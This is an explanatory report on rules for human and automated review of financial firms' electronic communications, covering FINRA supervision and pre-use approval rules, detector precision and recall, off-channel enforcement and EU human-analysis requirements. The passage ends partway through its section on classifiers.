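# Human review and AI in the supervision of regulated electronic communications

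## How firms record and supervise electronic communications

Communications surveillance means checking captured emails, chats, texts and calls for signs of misconduct or rule breaches. Financial firms do it because regulators hold them responsible for supervising their staff, and because misconduct in finance often leaves a written trail, such as a tip about an unannounced merger or a broker's promise that a fund cannot lose money. The staff of a large firm write far more messages than its compliance department could read, so software screens most of them and people read a small share, made up of messages the software flags and some the firm selects at random.

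### Keeping messages and supervising them

In the US, the rules a firm must follow depend on its business. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or on its own account. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. An investment adviser gives paid advice on securities or manages clients' money, and follows separate SEC rules. Banks are covered through their trading businesses. Many own a broker-dealer, and a bank that deals in swaps, a kind of derivative contract, must generally register as a swap dealer with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

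Broker-dealers, investment advisers and swap dealers must all keep messages, but the rules cover different ones. The duty is widest for broker-dealers. SEC Rule 17a-4, listed in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to preserve for at least three years every communication they send or receive that relates to their "business as such", including messages between colleagues. FINRA's *Books and Records* gives emails, instant messages, texts and chats as examples, and extends the duty to firms that let staff do business over outside apps. The eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* sets a narrower duty. Advisers must keep for five years written communications about advice, orders, investment performance and the movement of funds or securities. Swap dealers must keep records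 of spoken and written communications that lead to a swap, including telephone calls, voicemail and instant messages, under their own rule in the eCFR.

Supervision is a separate duty from recordkeeping. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker-dealer to have procedures for reviewing its staff's correspondence and internal messages, and makes a principal (a registered supervisor qualified to approve or review communications) responsible for the review. Advisers work under a more general rule. They must adopt and carry out policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, as Mondaq's *OCIE Cautions Advisers to Review Policies on Electronic Messaging* explains.

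FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), still the fullest official guidance on reviewing electronic messages, calls record-keeping a "separate, but equally important" obligation from supervision. A firm can meet one duty and fail the other, for example by archiving every email for three years without reading any of them. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, made the same distinction in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), which asked the SEC to greatly shorten the list of messages firms must keep without reducing their duty to supervise.

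### The path of one message

Suppose a bond trader writes to a client in a chat: "Keep this between us, the deal prices Thursday." Firms handle such messages in different ways, but this example follows a common path.

A firm first captures each message with a connector, which copies it from the chat platform into the firm's own systems. Firms mostly buy connectors from archiving vendors, which have to build one for each platform. According to the consultancy 17a-4, named after the SEC rule, firms usually handle chat on services such as Bloomberg by downloading the day's message files and loading them into the system that already holds their email, so that a compliance officer can check both in one place. The archive then stores the message with its sender, recipients and time, which completes the firm's recordkeeping before any supervision begins.

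Next the message goes through a detector, an automated tool that flags or scores messages. The detector can be a word list, a trained classifier or a large language model. A word list might match "keep this between us", or a classifier might score the whole message above the firm's cut-off. Either result creates an alert, which is a message or conversation that a detector has flagged for review. If the detector had not flagged the message, it would have stayed in the archive, and probably nobody would have read it unless it was picked for a random sample.

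A first-level reviewer opens the alert and typically sees the message, the phrase or score that triggered the alert, the surrounding conversation, and the names and departments of the people in it. The reviewer then either closes the alert or escalates it to someone more senior for investigation, but often lacks the information needed to decide. The chat alone may not show whether the bond deal is already public, which would make the trader's remark harmless, or still confidential, in which case the trader may have leaked inside information.

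The second-level investigator, usually in the compliance department, can look up whether the deal was on the firm's confidential list, pull the client's trades for that week, listen to recorded calls, read the trader's earlier alerts and interview the trader. The investigator can also close the case with reasons, recommend discipline, or refer the case to the lawyers and senior managers who decide whether to tell a regulator. Some reports are compulsory. Under Rule 3110, when a firm with an investment banking business investigates a suspicious trade and finds insider trading or manipulation, it must send FINRA a written report within five business days.

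"First-level" and "second-level" are the industry's labels. FINRA refers instead to supervisors and the people to whom they delegate review, who need not be registered. The difference matters because the principal who delegates a review remains responsible for it, even if a junior analyst or contractor reads the trader's messages. The firm's procedures must also give that reviewer a way to escalate problems. Compliance staff may review messages that a line supervisor has already cleared, which FINRA suggests for branches where problems have been found.

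The detector discards most messages, the first-level reviewer closes most of the rest, and investigators see only the cases that remain.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

Three fractions describe how much gets lost. All of them depend on what counts as a relevant message, which here means one that a competent reviewer with full context should escalate.

- Prevalence is the share of messages in a set that are relevant: relevant messages ÷ all messages.
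- Precision is the share of alerts that are relevant: relevant alerts ÷ all alerts.
- Recall is the share of all relevant messages that the process catches: relevant messages caught ÷ all relevant messages.

Suppose 5 of 100 messages are relevant, a prevalence of 5%. The detector flags 10 messages, of which 4 are relevant. Its precision is 4/10, or 40%, so the reviewer has to read six irrelevant messages. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%. The reviewer then escalates 3 of the 4 relevant messages and closes the other by mistake, so the recall of detector and reviewer together is 3/5, or 60%. Two firms could therefore report recall of 80% and 60% for the same system, and a recall figure means little unless the reader knows whether it includes human review.

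A firm can calculate precision from its own queue, because someone has read every alert in it. Recall is harder to calculate because the fifth relevant message is among the 90 that the detector did not flag, and no one has read those. Overall accuracy is no substitute, since a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 95 of the 100 messages.

Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa, and a single score can hide this trade-off. *ReguSim* (2026) tested current language models on simulated trading records, not staff messages. The models had to decide whether each of 900 marked records belonged to a manipulation scheme. The test reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 53% for the detector in the example above. Kimi scored 70.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 70.0%, but Kimi found more of the manipulation and raised more false alerts, while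 Claude Fable balanced precision and recall more evenly. A firm with few reviewers could reasonably choose a different model from a firm that has had a recent scandal.

### From reading everything to word lists and models

FINRA's predecessors, the NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, once required firms to review all correspondence in which their brokers solicited or carried out securities transactions. Email made that rule hard to follow, and in 1998 the regulators let firms design review procedures to suit their business. Firms then reviewed a selection of correspondence instead of all of it, and they needed a way to choose what to review.

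Two review methods became widespread: word lists and random samples. InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance* reported that by the time of the 2007 guidance, most firms were using software to search emails for problem words. A word list is cheap to run and easy to explain to an examiner, but it flags harmless messages and misses problematic ones. FINRA pointed out that a list containing the word "guarantee" would flag every email whose standard disclaimer used it. The lists of the time also could not search encrypted files or pictures of text, and brokers could evade them by avoiding the listed words. FINRA therefore told firms to keep their lists confidential and to check periodically that they still worked. It also accepted that a firm need not read every match, provided it recorded why.

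A random sample doesn't miss messages in this way, because it is chosen without regard to content, but it finds very few relevant ones. In the 100-message example, a reviewer who read 10 messages at random would find an average of 0.5 relevant messages, compared with 4 among the 10 that the detector selected. FINRA set no minimum percentage for sampling. It suggested that firms might read more messages from an employee with a disciplinary record and consider using word lists and samples together, since each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Some small firms had complained that they could afford neither kind of software, and FINRA allowed them to review messages by hand.

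Firms next adopted classifiers, statistical models that learn from messages people have labelled as relevant or harmless and then score new ones. Classifiers can detect suspicious combinations of ordinary words that nobody thought to put on a list, but they repeat earlier reviewers' oversights. Large language models go further because a firm can give them a written policy and a whole conversation and ask whether the conversation breaches the policy.

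There is still little published evidence on using language models to supervise regulated communications. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) lists compliance monitoring and the processing of correspondence among possible uses in finance, but did not build tools for them. *FinGuard* (2026) built a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, that detects breaches of financial regulation and can adapt to an unfamiliar policy using only the policy document. On the project's own benchmark, it beat much larger general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. However, the benchmark consists of exchanges between people and AI systems. Messages from traders who know that someone may be reading, and who write in half-sentences and private jokes, are likely to be harder to assess.

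### The off-channel cases

Archives miss off-channel communications, which are business messages that staff send through apps or devices that the firm does not capture. In 2007 one commenter on the guidance objected to including text messages among the communications that firms had to supervise, because surveillance systems generally could not capture them. FINRA replied that the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and audience, whatever its form. It expected firms to forbid business with the public on personal devices unless they could supervise, receive and retain the messages.

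Many firms banned business communication on unapproved channels, but their staff used them anyway. The first big case came in December 2021, against the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), employees often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email between at least January 2018 and November 2020, and the firm preserved none of these messages. They did so openly, as did managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the ban. When SEC investigators sent subpoenas on other matters, the firm frequently did not search personal phones, and some evidence was permanently lost. The firm admitted the facts and paid $125 million. On the same day, the CFTC (2021) fined JPMorgan companies, including the bank itself, a further $75 million for record-keeping and supervision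 failures.

A long series of settlements followed, and Mondaq's *SEC Collects $390 Million In Latest Crackdown On 'Off-Channel' Communications* (2024) covers most of them: 16 firms settled for $1.1 billion in September 2022, more than 20 firms in 2023, the first stand-alone investment adviser in April 2024, and 26 firms for $393 million that August. The violation was failing to keep the texts; texting a client was not itself unlawful. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, observed that many of the firms had suitable policies but had failed to carry them out and monitor them. In a round of 12 firms in September 2024, Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty because it had reported itself and worked to comply, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties*. Another 12 firms settled in January 2025, which White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last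 Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) described as possibly the end of the sweep.

SIFMA counted over 90 SEC cases concerning off-channel communications, with more than $2.2 billion in penalties. The SEC later counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, according to a release carried in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Adding the CFTC's fines brings the total to nearly $3.6 billion, according to Compliance Week's *Table SEC CFTC off channel communications penalties*.

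Critics dispute whether the penalties were deserved, and the SEC has reversed its position. Its present leadership says the cases identified no direct harm to investors and misallocated the agency's resources. SIFMA adds that the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to comply. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when the sweep began, had argued that missing records obstruct examinations and investigations, and recalled that participants in the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 had used unofficial channels. The critics have a point about the size of the fines, because regulators fined firms for missing records without showing what the records contained. But the lack of proven harm is weak evidence that there was none, because firms did not keep the messages that might have proved it.

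Gaps in capture matter more for the design of human review than the dispute over penalties, because no reviewer or detector can check a message that the firm did not capture. If the staff in the 100-message example also sent 5 relevant messages over WhatsApp, the detector would still flag 10 messages and the reviewer would still escalate 3. Precision would be unchanged, and recall measured on the archive would still be 60%. But recall across all the relevant messages the staff sent would fall to 3/10, or 30%. A better detector or a more careful reviewer could raise it to 50% at most.

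Closing that gap takes other tools. In 2007, FINRA suggested several, including blocking outside email sites on the firm's network, testing that the block works, and having staff certify regularly that they follow the policy. The JPMorgan case is a reason to be wary of relying on certifications, because the supervisors were breaking the rule themselves. Surveillance can help a little, since people often arrange to leave a monitored channel while they are still on it. For example, a detector can flag an archived chat that ends "text me on my other phone".

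## What the rules require a person to do

FINRA's rules make a principal at a broker-dealer responsible for reviewing messages on certain subjects, and let the firm decide how much more to check. No US rule requires the firm to have people read every message it captures, or any fixed percentage of them. The main exception is that a principal must approve material for a wide retail audience, such as a mass email recommending a fund, before the firm uses it. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop that requirement for most such material. EU law expressly requires human analysis of orders and trades, but not of messages.

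FINRA's rules bind member firms once the SEC has approved them. Its guidance notices and annual oversight reports create no new duties, but they show how FINRA interprets the rules. Their wording ranges from "must" to "should" to "may want to consider".

### Which messages a firm must review

FINRA Rule 3110(b)(4) requires a firm to have procedures for reviewing internal messages and correspondence (messages exchanged with individual customers or small groups) about its investment banking or securities business. The procedures must suit the firm's business, size, structure and customers. The review of incoming and outgoing correspondence must identify customer complaints, instructions, matters involving funds and securities, and messages on subjects that other rules require firms to review. The review of internal messages must identify only that last category.

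FINRA's *SEC Approves New Supervision Rules* (Regulatory Notice 14-10, 2014), which introduced the present rule, gives examples of the compulsory subjects. They include discussions between research analysts and other departments about the contents of a research report, and changes to the name on an account in connection with a customer's order. A client's email reading "I never agreed to this purchase, please return the money" is both a complaint and an instruction, so the firm's procedures must be able to find it. Messages between two colleagues about booking a meeting room do not involve a compulsory subject.

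FINRA has confirmed that the rule's numbered notes, called supplementary material, carry the same weight as the rest of the rule. Under note .06, the firm uses "risk-based principles" to decide how far to review everything outside the compulsory subjects, giving most attention to areas where violations are most likely or would do the most harm. If the firm lets any correspondence go out before review, it must train staff in its procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to check that staff follow them. The note does not set these conditions for internal messages. A firm with no research department does not need to search its internal chats for research conflicts, as long as its procedures record why.

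When FINRA was preparing the rule, two commenters argued that allowing risk-based review of transactions and correspondence would weaken supervision. FINRA kept risk-based review, and the SEC approved the rule in December 2013. A firm's whole supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. FINRA has long accepted that no system can guarantee compliance, and asks that it be the product of sound thinking and "within the bounds of common sense". A firm therefore does not necessarily violate the rule by missing one bad message, but it might by running a review that nobody could have expected to find such messages.

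### Who may do the reviewing

Although Rule 3110(b)(4) requires a registered principal to conduct the reviews, note .08 allows the delegation described earlier. The principal must take reasonable steps to ensure the delegates do the work properly, and should keep enough evidence to show overall control. A principal who assigned all alerts to a contractor and never looked at the contractor's decisions would struggle to produce that evidence.

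Under Regulatory Notice 07-59 (FINRA, 2007), reviewers must have enough knowledge, experience and training, and the firm should be able to demonstrate this, for instance from their years in the industry, professional licences or familiarity with the firm's products. The firm must also be able to review correspondence in every language it uses to do business with the public. If a reviewer is not fluent in the language of an email, the firm should have it interpreted by someone who neither wrote nor received it.

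Reviewers also need some independence. Nobody may review their own messages unless the firm's size or structure leaves no reasonable alternative. Under Rule 3110(b)(6), supervisors also generally may not report to the people they supervise, or depend on them for pay or continued employment. A firm that cannot comply because of its size or the supervisor's seniority must document the reasons. Firms must also have procedures to stop other conflicts from compromising supervision, such as a supervisor's reluctance to challenge a broker who brings in much of the firm's revenue.

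Note .08 permits delegation to "persons", and FINRA does not treat software as a person. In the 2014 notice, FINRA described using an electronic surveillance tool as "a direct exercise of supervision by the supervisor", even when a delegate operates it. The supervisor is responsible for any deficiency in the tool's criteria that leaves the system unreasonably designed. If a firm sells risky bonds to retired people and its word list contains no term for a promised return, the supervisor is responsible for the omission, even if a vendor wrote the list.

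### What counts as a review

Note .07 requires a record that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date of review, and the action the firm took on any significant regulatory issue. The note ends with the sentence "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." FINRA told firms in 2007 to remind their reviewers of this, and it became part of the rule in 2014.

The sentence rules out clicking through a queue to empty it, but it does not describe an adequate review. The rule does not set a minimum reading time or require written reasons when a reviewer closes a harmless message. Notice 07-59 partly fills this gap by telling firms to brief reviewers on what to look for, such as inside information, undisclosed gifts, rumours, and front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's order. The briefing matters because a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for could spend as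 long on a chat as one who does and still miss the problem.

FINRA applies a different test to software. Under the 2014 notice, when a surveillance tool reviews a message and does not select it for further review, the firm can comply with note .07 if the tool electronically records that it reviewed the message. In the earlier 100-message example, the detector's log could serve as evidence of review for the 90 messages it did not flag, although no person has seen them. For those 90, people exercise the judgement the rule requires when they choose the words, scores and staff that the detector covers, which is why FINRA holds the supervisor responsible for the criteria.

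The rules are less clear about automatic closure, in which software dismisses an alert that no person has read. FINRA's 2014 passage is about messages that a tool does not select, whereas an alert exists because part of the system did select the message. Supporters of automatic closure can point to Notice 07-59, which lets a firm leave some word-list matches unread if it records its rationale. But FINRA has not stated, in the 2014 notice or in its later guidance on AI, that a language model's decision to close an alert satisfies note .07, so a firm that relies on automatic closure is extending the guidance by analogy.

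### Choosing what people read

Firms have the most freedom in choosing which messages a person reviews. Notice 07-59 discusses the two methods used at the time, word lists and random samples, in more practical detail than any later FINRA text.

A word list should reflect the firm's business and customers, including industry jargon and the foreign languages used in its branches. The software should be able to search attachments, or at least identify those it may not be able to search. FINRA wanted lists comprehensive enough to produce "a meaningful sample" of flagged messages, so a firm should not trim its list just to reduce the reviewers' workload. A firm that buys its software should assess the vendor beforehand and keep monitoring how well the product works. If it loses confidence in the list, it should consider adding a random review of messages.

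The size of a random sample must be reasonable in the circumstances. A firm can set different percentages for different branches, departments or individuals. If each broker sends 2,000 messages a month, for example, a firm might read 1% (20 messages) from most brokers and 10% (200 messages) from a broker under special supervision. FINRA endorses neither percentage. It also suggests concentrated reviews of particular employees' email after a customer complaint, an internal audit or an examination raises concerns.

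The firm also decides the timing of reviews. It should set reasonable deadlines for reviewers, considering how quickly a review loses its usefulness. For example, FINRA says a firm with mainly retail customers may need more frequent reviews than one that serves only institutions. The firm should monitor whether reviewers meet the deadlines and quantities in its procedures.

These choices become more binding once a firm writes them down, because Rule 3110 requires it to enforce its own procedures. If a firm's procedures specify a 5% sample and its reviewers read only 2%, the firm has a compliance problem even though FINRA prescribes no percentage.

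FINRA said Notice 07-59 created no new supervisory requirements. It also warned that the guidance offers no safe harbour, so a firm that follows it can still face charges if its supervision is deficient. But the notice uses "must" in several instructions. For example, firms that use automated tools "must have an understanding of the limitations" of those tools and should consider what further review is needed as a result. FINRA repeated the point in 2014. It had encrypted files and pictures of text in mind, but the instruction applies equally well to a language model that misclassifies sarcastic messages.

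### How FINRA applies the rules to AI

In June 2024 FINRA reminded firms how its rules apply to generative AI, meaning software that produces text or other content in response to prompts. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09) does not add or remove any requirements. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so a firm has the same duties under Rule 3110 whether it screens messages with a word list or a language model.

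FINRA wrote in the notice that if a firm uses generative AI to review electronic correspondence, its procedures "should address" how it governs the technology. That includes managing the risk of model errors, protecting the privacy and integrity of data, and checking that the model is reliable and accurate. The firm should evaluate a tool before deploying it. The same rules apply when the AI comes from a vendor, including as a new feature in a product the firm already uses.

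FINRA's one surveillance example in the notice is a tool that summarises possible evidence of market abuse or insider trading for a firm's "(human) compliance personnel". FINRA evidently expected a person to read the summaries, but it offered the tool as an example of a promising use and did not require a human reader.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, is more often relevant to human review, and its wording is softer. The 2024 notice used "should address", while *GenAI* states that a firm's procedures "may consider" the integrity, reliability and accuracy of an AI model that is part of its supervisory system. It then lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs, which may include keeping logs, tracking which model version the firm used, and "human-in-the-loop review of model outputs",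 with regular checks for errors or bias. Human-in-the-loop review means that a person checks or approves what the system produces.

FINRA warns that AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may act "without human validation and approval". It suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight, how to track agents' actions, and how to restrict what agents can do. All of these questions would apply to an agent that could look up trades, read a chat and close an alert.

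Human-in-the-loop review is therefore a suggestion, and a firm does not break a FINRA rule merely by omitting it. The section draws on a survey of firms and on FINRA's contacts with other regulators, and reports that member firms most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. It contains no examination findings, so it is not evidence that FINRA has faulted firms for lacking human review.

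Omitting human checks would still be risky. The principal must be able to defend the system's design, and a firm whose staff never compare a model's decisions with their own reading has little basis for claiming the model is accurate. Human checking is one of the few ways to gather evidence of accuracy, so Rule 3110 gives firms much of their practical reason to follow the suggestion.

### Pre-use approval under the current rule

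FINRA Rule 2210, which governs communications with the public, contains the clearest requirement for a human decision. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-14, *Communications with the Public* (2026), describes the current requirements and proposes changes to them.

The rule sorts written communications by audience. A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer in the same period. An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors. All three must be fair and balanced, and none may contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A firm can choose its own review procedures for correspondence and institutional communications. But a qualified registered principal must approve a retail communication before the firm publishes it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first (pre-use approval).

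The two most relevant exceptions to pre-use approval are posts on an interactive online forum and communications that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not promote the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise both as they supervise correspondence. In 2007, FINRA still treated message-board posts as advertisements, which a principal had to approve in writing before use.

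The exception for interactive posts depends on a distinction between static and interactive content that FINRA now considers difficult to apply. Static content, such as a profile page, stays up for a long time, whereas interactive content resembles a conversation. A post that only its author can edit looks static, but it may count as interactive if others can comment on it or share it in real time. FINRA also doubts that the distinction corresponds to risk. A paid influencer with no qualifications and an undisclosed conflict of interest can mislead investors in either format.

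AI makes the categories even harder to use. Suppose a broker uses AI to draft an email recommending a fund and sends it to 25 retail customers on Monday. The email is correspondence, and the firm's procedures may allow review afterwards. If the broker sends the same email to one more retail customer on Friday, it becomes a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before Monday. A chatbot could send the same message to more than 25 retail customers in minutes, with nobody counting recipients. Under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's messages are correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature, and the firm is as responsible for them as it is for messages people write.

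### The proposal to replace it

On July 9, 2026, FINRA proposed to replace the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use with a standard close to the one that already governs institutional communications. Each firm would write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of retail communication need that approval. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that the firm's communications meet the content standards, which would not change.

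In deciding, firms should consider eight factors, which FINRA would write into the rule's supplementary material:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how familiar the firm or its employee is with it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including anyone paid to help create it and anyone who endorses it;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes the firm's products or services;
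4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems that the firm or regulators have found in its communications about particular products, services or methods.

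The list is not exhaustive, and FINRA assigns no weights to the factors. Suppose a firm wants to publish a short article explaining what a bond is and a video in which a paid influencer recommends a fund that uses borrowed money to magnify returns. The article raises few of the factors, while the video raises at least four, namely the complex product, the unqualified presenter, the recommendation and the medium. A sensible firm would have a principal approve the video before publishing it and might publish the article without approval. The proposal would not itself require approval of the video, but a firm that published it unapproved would have to defend its procedures as reasonably designed.

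A firm that did not review all its retail communications before first use would have further obligations. Its procedures should provide for training staff, documenting the training, and using surveillance and follow-up to check that staff comply. Note .06 of Rule 3110 already sets nearly the same conditions for correspondence. The firm would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and give it to FINRA on request. FINRA does not specify what share of communications people must read after publication.

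Some human approval would still be required. A qualified principal would have to review retail research reports before use and approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Firms could also keep approving every communication in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable.

The proposal would also postpone one of FINRA's own checks. Firms must currently file certain fund communications that contain performance rankings or comparisons the firms compiled themselves, and wait for FINRA's staff to clear them before publication. Reviews of pre-use filings took an average of 17 business days in 2025. Under the proposal, firms could publish this material immediately and file it within 10 business days. New firms, however, would in practice face advance review for longer, because their year of compulsory pre-use filing would start with their first filing instead of the date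 they joined FINRA.

### What the proposal would allow AI to do

FINRA states in the notice that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system for supervising communications, "provided they are vetted, tested and monitored". It cites its 2026 oversight report, which lists testing and monitoring among the practices that firms may want to consider. The notice presents these suggestions as conditions. Neither document has the force of a rule, and the eight factors do not mention AI, but a firm would be unwise to treat testing as optional just because the report's wording is milder.

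Commenters had told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal does not fit with extensive use of AI to "supervise, review or approve" retail communications. In response, FINRA gives firms discretion over which items a principal approves. It does not say that AI may replace the principal where a firm's procedures require approval. It still expects firms to have written procedures for review by a qualified principal, and suggests that they consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool.

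That suggestion shifts some of the human work from individual messages to the system that writes or checks them. This makes sense for material that AI produces in bulk, because a principal who approves 50 AI-written emails learns only about those 50, and a fault in the model or its instructions may recur in thousands the principal never sees. Testing the model for prohibited claims and missing risk warnings could expose the fault earlier. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, so people would still need to read some of the messages the model sends.

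FINRA also asked firms how they use AI to review or approve communications and how much human oversight is involved. It separately asked what difficulties they have in supervising and keeping automatically generated factual messages, such as account balances and order updates.

### The debate over the proposal

FINRA argues that if principals spend less time on harmless posts, they can examine risky ones more closely, and firms can communicate faster. It acknowledges that the change may reduce oversight of some communications, but expects no material loss of investor protection. It also expects firms to face initial costs for new procedures and possibly continuing costs for training and surveillance, and says smaller firms may find the transition harder.

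Arroyave, a commenter with operational experience of communications supervision, strongly supports the risk-based approach but thinks FINRA has underestimated the practical difficulty. Arroyave argues that supervision begins with capture, which the off-channel cases support, and that FINRA gives too little guidance on governing the technology used for supervision. Surveillance after publication would do little about a broker's video on a platform that the firm's archive does not reach, whereas pre-use approval at least requires the broker to show someone the video first.

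Other groups had stated their general positions a year earlier, in response to a broader FINRA request about the modern workplace. SIFMA (2025) argued that firms now supervise staff through centralised electronic systems instead of in person, and asked for a risk-based approach to classifying and inspecting offices. The same reasoning supports risk-based review of communications, although that part of the letter was about offices. NASAA (2025), which represents state securities regulators, wanted any modernisation to be "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first.

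State regulators and investors' lawyers have since objected to another proposed change to Rule 2210, on projections of investment performance. NASAA (2026) recalled that a 2023 version would have excluded the vast majority of retail investors from receiving projections because those investors might misunderstand them or rely on them too heavily. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposes the amended proposal because it considers projections of future returns inherently misleading in most circumstances.

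Those letters do not address pre-use approval. If both proposals took effect, though, more firms could show projections to retail investors, and each firm would decide whether a principal had to approve the projections first. Performance data is one of the eight factors, so a careful firm would probably require approval, and the investors most at risk would be the customers of less careful firms.

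The disagreement is about timing. Pre-use approval can stop a misleading claim before anyone sees it, while later surveillance may find it after investors have acted on it. In discussing fund rankings that firms could publish before filing, FINRA concedes that retail investors might receive and act on false information before anyone corrects it. But advance approval also misses problems. A principal must first approve all the communications that firms file, yet FINRA's staff still find faults in a substantial minority of them.

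FINRA's evidence does not settle whether the new standard works. Its figures cover retail communications that firms had to file. The most direct test would be to compare them with the error rate for correspondence and institutional communications, where firms already use risk-based review, but FINRA does not provide a comparable rate. The case for exempting low-risk material is reasonable, but FINRA's expectation of no material loss is a forecast. The proposal would also be easier to judge if FINRA said what surveillance it would accept as adequate, for instance whether a firm whose broker publishes 40 podcast episodes a month could listen to a sample.

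Comments closed on September 11, 2026. A request for comment is an early stage of rulemaking. To change Rule 2210, FINRA must file a proposed rule change with the SEC and obtain its approval. Until the SEC approves a change, the existing requirement for pre-use approval still applies.

### Human analysis in EU and UK market abuse rules

The EU's requirement is more explicit about human involvement, but it covers orders and transactions rather than communications. Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/957, which supplements the EU Market Abuse Regulation, requires trading venues and firms that professionally arrange or execute transactions to ensure an "appropriate level of human analysis" when monitoring, detecting and identifying orders and transactions that could involve insider dealing or market manipulation. They may use software to raise alerts, but they cannot leave the whole process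 to it.

The requirement does not extend to reading employees' messages. An analyst investigating a suspicious trade may well read the trader's chats to understand it, but the regulation does not require human analysis of every chat or every alert from a communications detector. It also does not quantify "appropriate". A firm that cites it as a rule on communications surveillance is applying a trade surveillance standard to communications, which may be good practice, but the text does not require it.

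The UK copied the regulation, including its human-analysis requirement, into domestic law when it stopped applying EU law at the end of 2020. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for maintaining the UK version.

The nearest US equivalent for trades is FINRA Rule 3110(b)(2), which requires a registered principal to review a broker-dealer's securities transactions but lets the firm use a risk-based system instead of examining each one in detail. If technology selects the transactions that merit further review, FINRA requires a principal to review the parameters it uses and document that review in writing. The EU, by contrast, asks for human analysis in the search for suspicious trades.

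The table summarises when review must happen and what a person must do. Except where marked, it describes current US requirements for broker-dealers.

| Type of communication | When review happens | Must a person do it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence with 25 or fewer retail customers in 30 days | Before or after sending, as the firm's procedures provide | A principal is responsible and may delegate. No person need read messages that a suitable tool reviews and does not select | FINRA Rule 3110(b)(4) and notes .06–.08; FINRA Notice 14-10 |
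| Internal messages | As the firm's procedures provide | As for correspondence, with fewer compulsory subjects | FINRA Rule 3110(b)(4) and notes .06–.08 |
| Institutional communications | As the firm's procedures provide | No general requirement for a principal's pre-use approval | FINRA Notice 26-14, describing Rule 2210 |
| Retail communications that recommend or promote, outside interactive forums | Before use or filing, whichever is earlier | Yes, a qualified principal, subject to limited exceptions | FINRA Notice 26-14, describing Rule 2210 |
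| Interactive posts, and retail communications that neither recommend nor promote | Before or after use, as for correspondence | As for correspondence | FINRA Notice 26-14, describing Rule 2210 |
| Chatbot messages to customers | Depends on audience and content | Same as for a message written by a person | FINRA Notice 26-14 |
| Proposed: most retail communications | Before use for the categories the firm selects | A principal approves the selected categories; training and surveillance support the rest | FINRA Notice 26-14 |
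| Proposed: retail research reports | Before use, as now | Yes, a qualified principal | FINRA Notice 26-14 |
| EU, for comparison: orders and trades, not messages | During monitoring and detection | Yes, an "appropriate level of human analysis" | Delegated Regulation 2016/957 |

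## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

FINRA lets each firm choose its detector and holds the supervisor responsible for the result. The detector determines which relevant messages reviewers can find and how many harmless ones they must read to find them. The most useful measure for comparing detectors is the number of relevant messages reviewers escalate per hour of review. A short queue may only mean that the detector misses more relevant messages. Current public tests don't use messages from financial staff, so a firm has to compare detectors on its own archive.

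### Word lists

Many word lists add conditions and exclusions to their search terms. A rule might flag "guarantee" only within five words of "return" or "profit", and ignore the firm's standard disclaimer. NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software, says in *Communications Surveillance Is Catching Up* (2026) that searches that take account of the surrounding words can reduce false alerts.

Exclusions need careful wording. Suppose a broker writes "I guarantee you'll double your money" above a disclaimer that also contains "guarantee". A rule that skips only the disclaimer's text will still flag the broker's sentence, but one that skips any message containing the disclaimer will miss this email and nearly every other one the firm sends to clients.

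Deleting a noisy word has a drawback too. Suppose most matches for "gift" concern birthday presents for relatives. A broker-dealer that dropped the word would have a shorter queue, but it could miss undisclosed gifts, which FINRA tells firms to brief reviewers about.

Word lists reliably catch exact phrases but miss paraphrases. A list containing "keep this between us" would flag the bond trader's message from the earlier example, but not "this stays at the table". A list also misses a promise split across two messages, as the vendor MirrorWeb points out in *the complete guide to reducing false positives in communications monitoring*. Adding a phrase takes minutes, though the firm should first test it on past messages to see how many alerts it produces. The reviewer sees the matching phrase, which explains why the software raised the alert but not which rule the message might break.

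### Classifiers

The firm sets a classifier's threshold, the score above which a message becomes an alert. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up weights for the features it finds in a message and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

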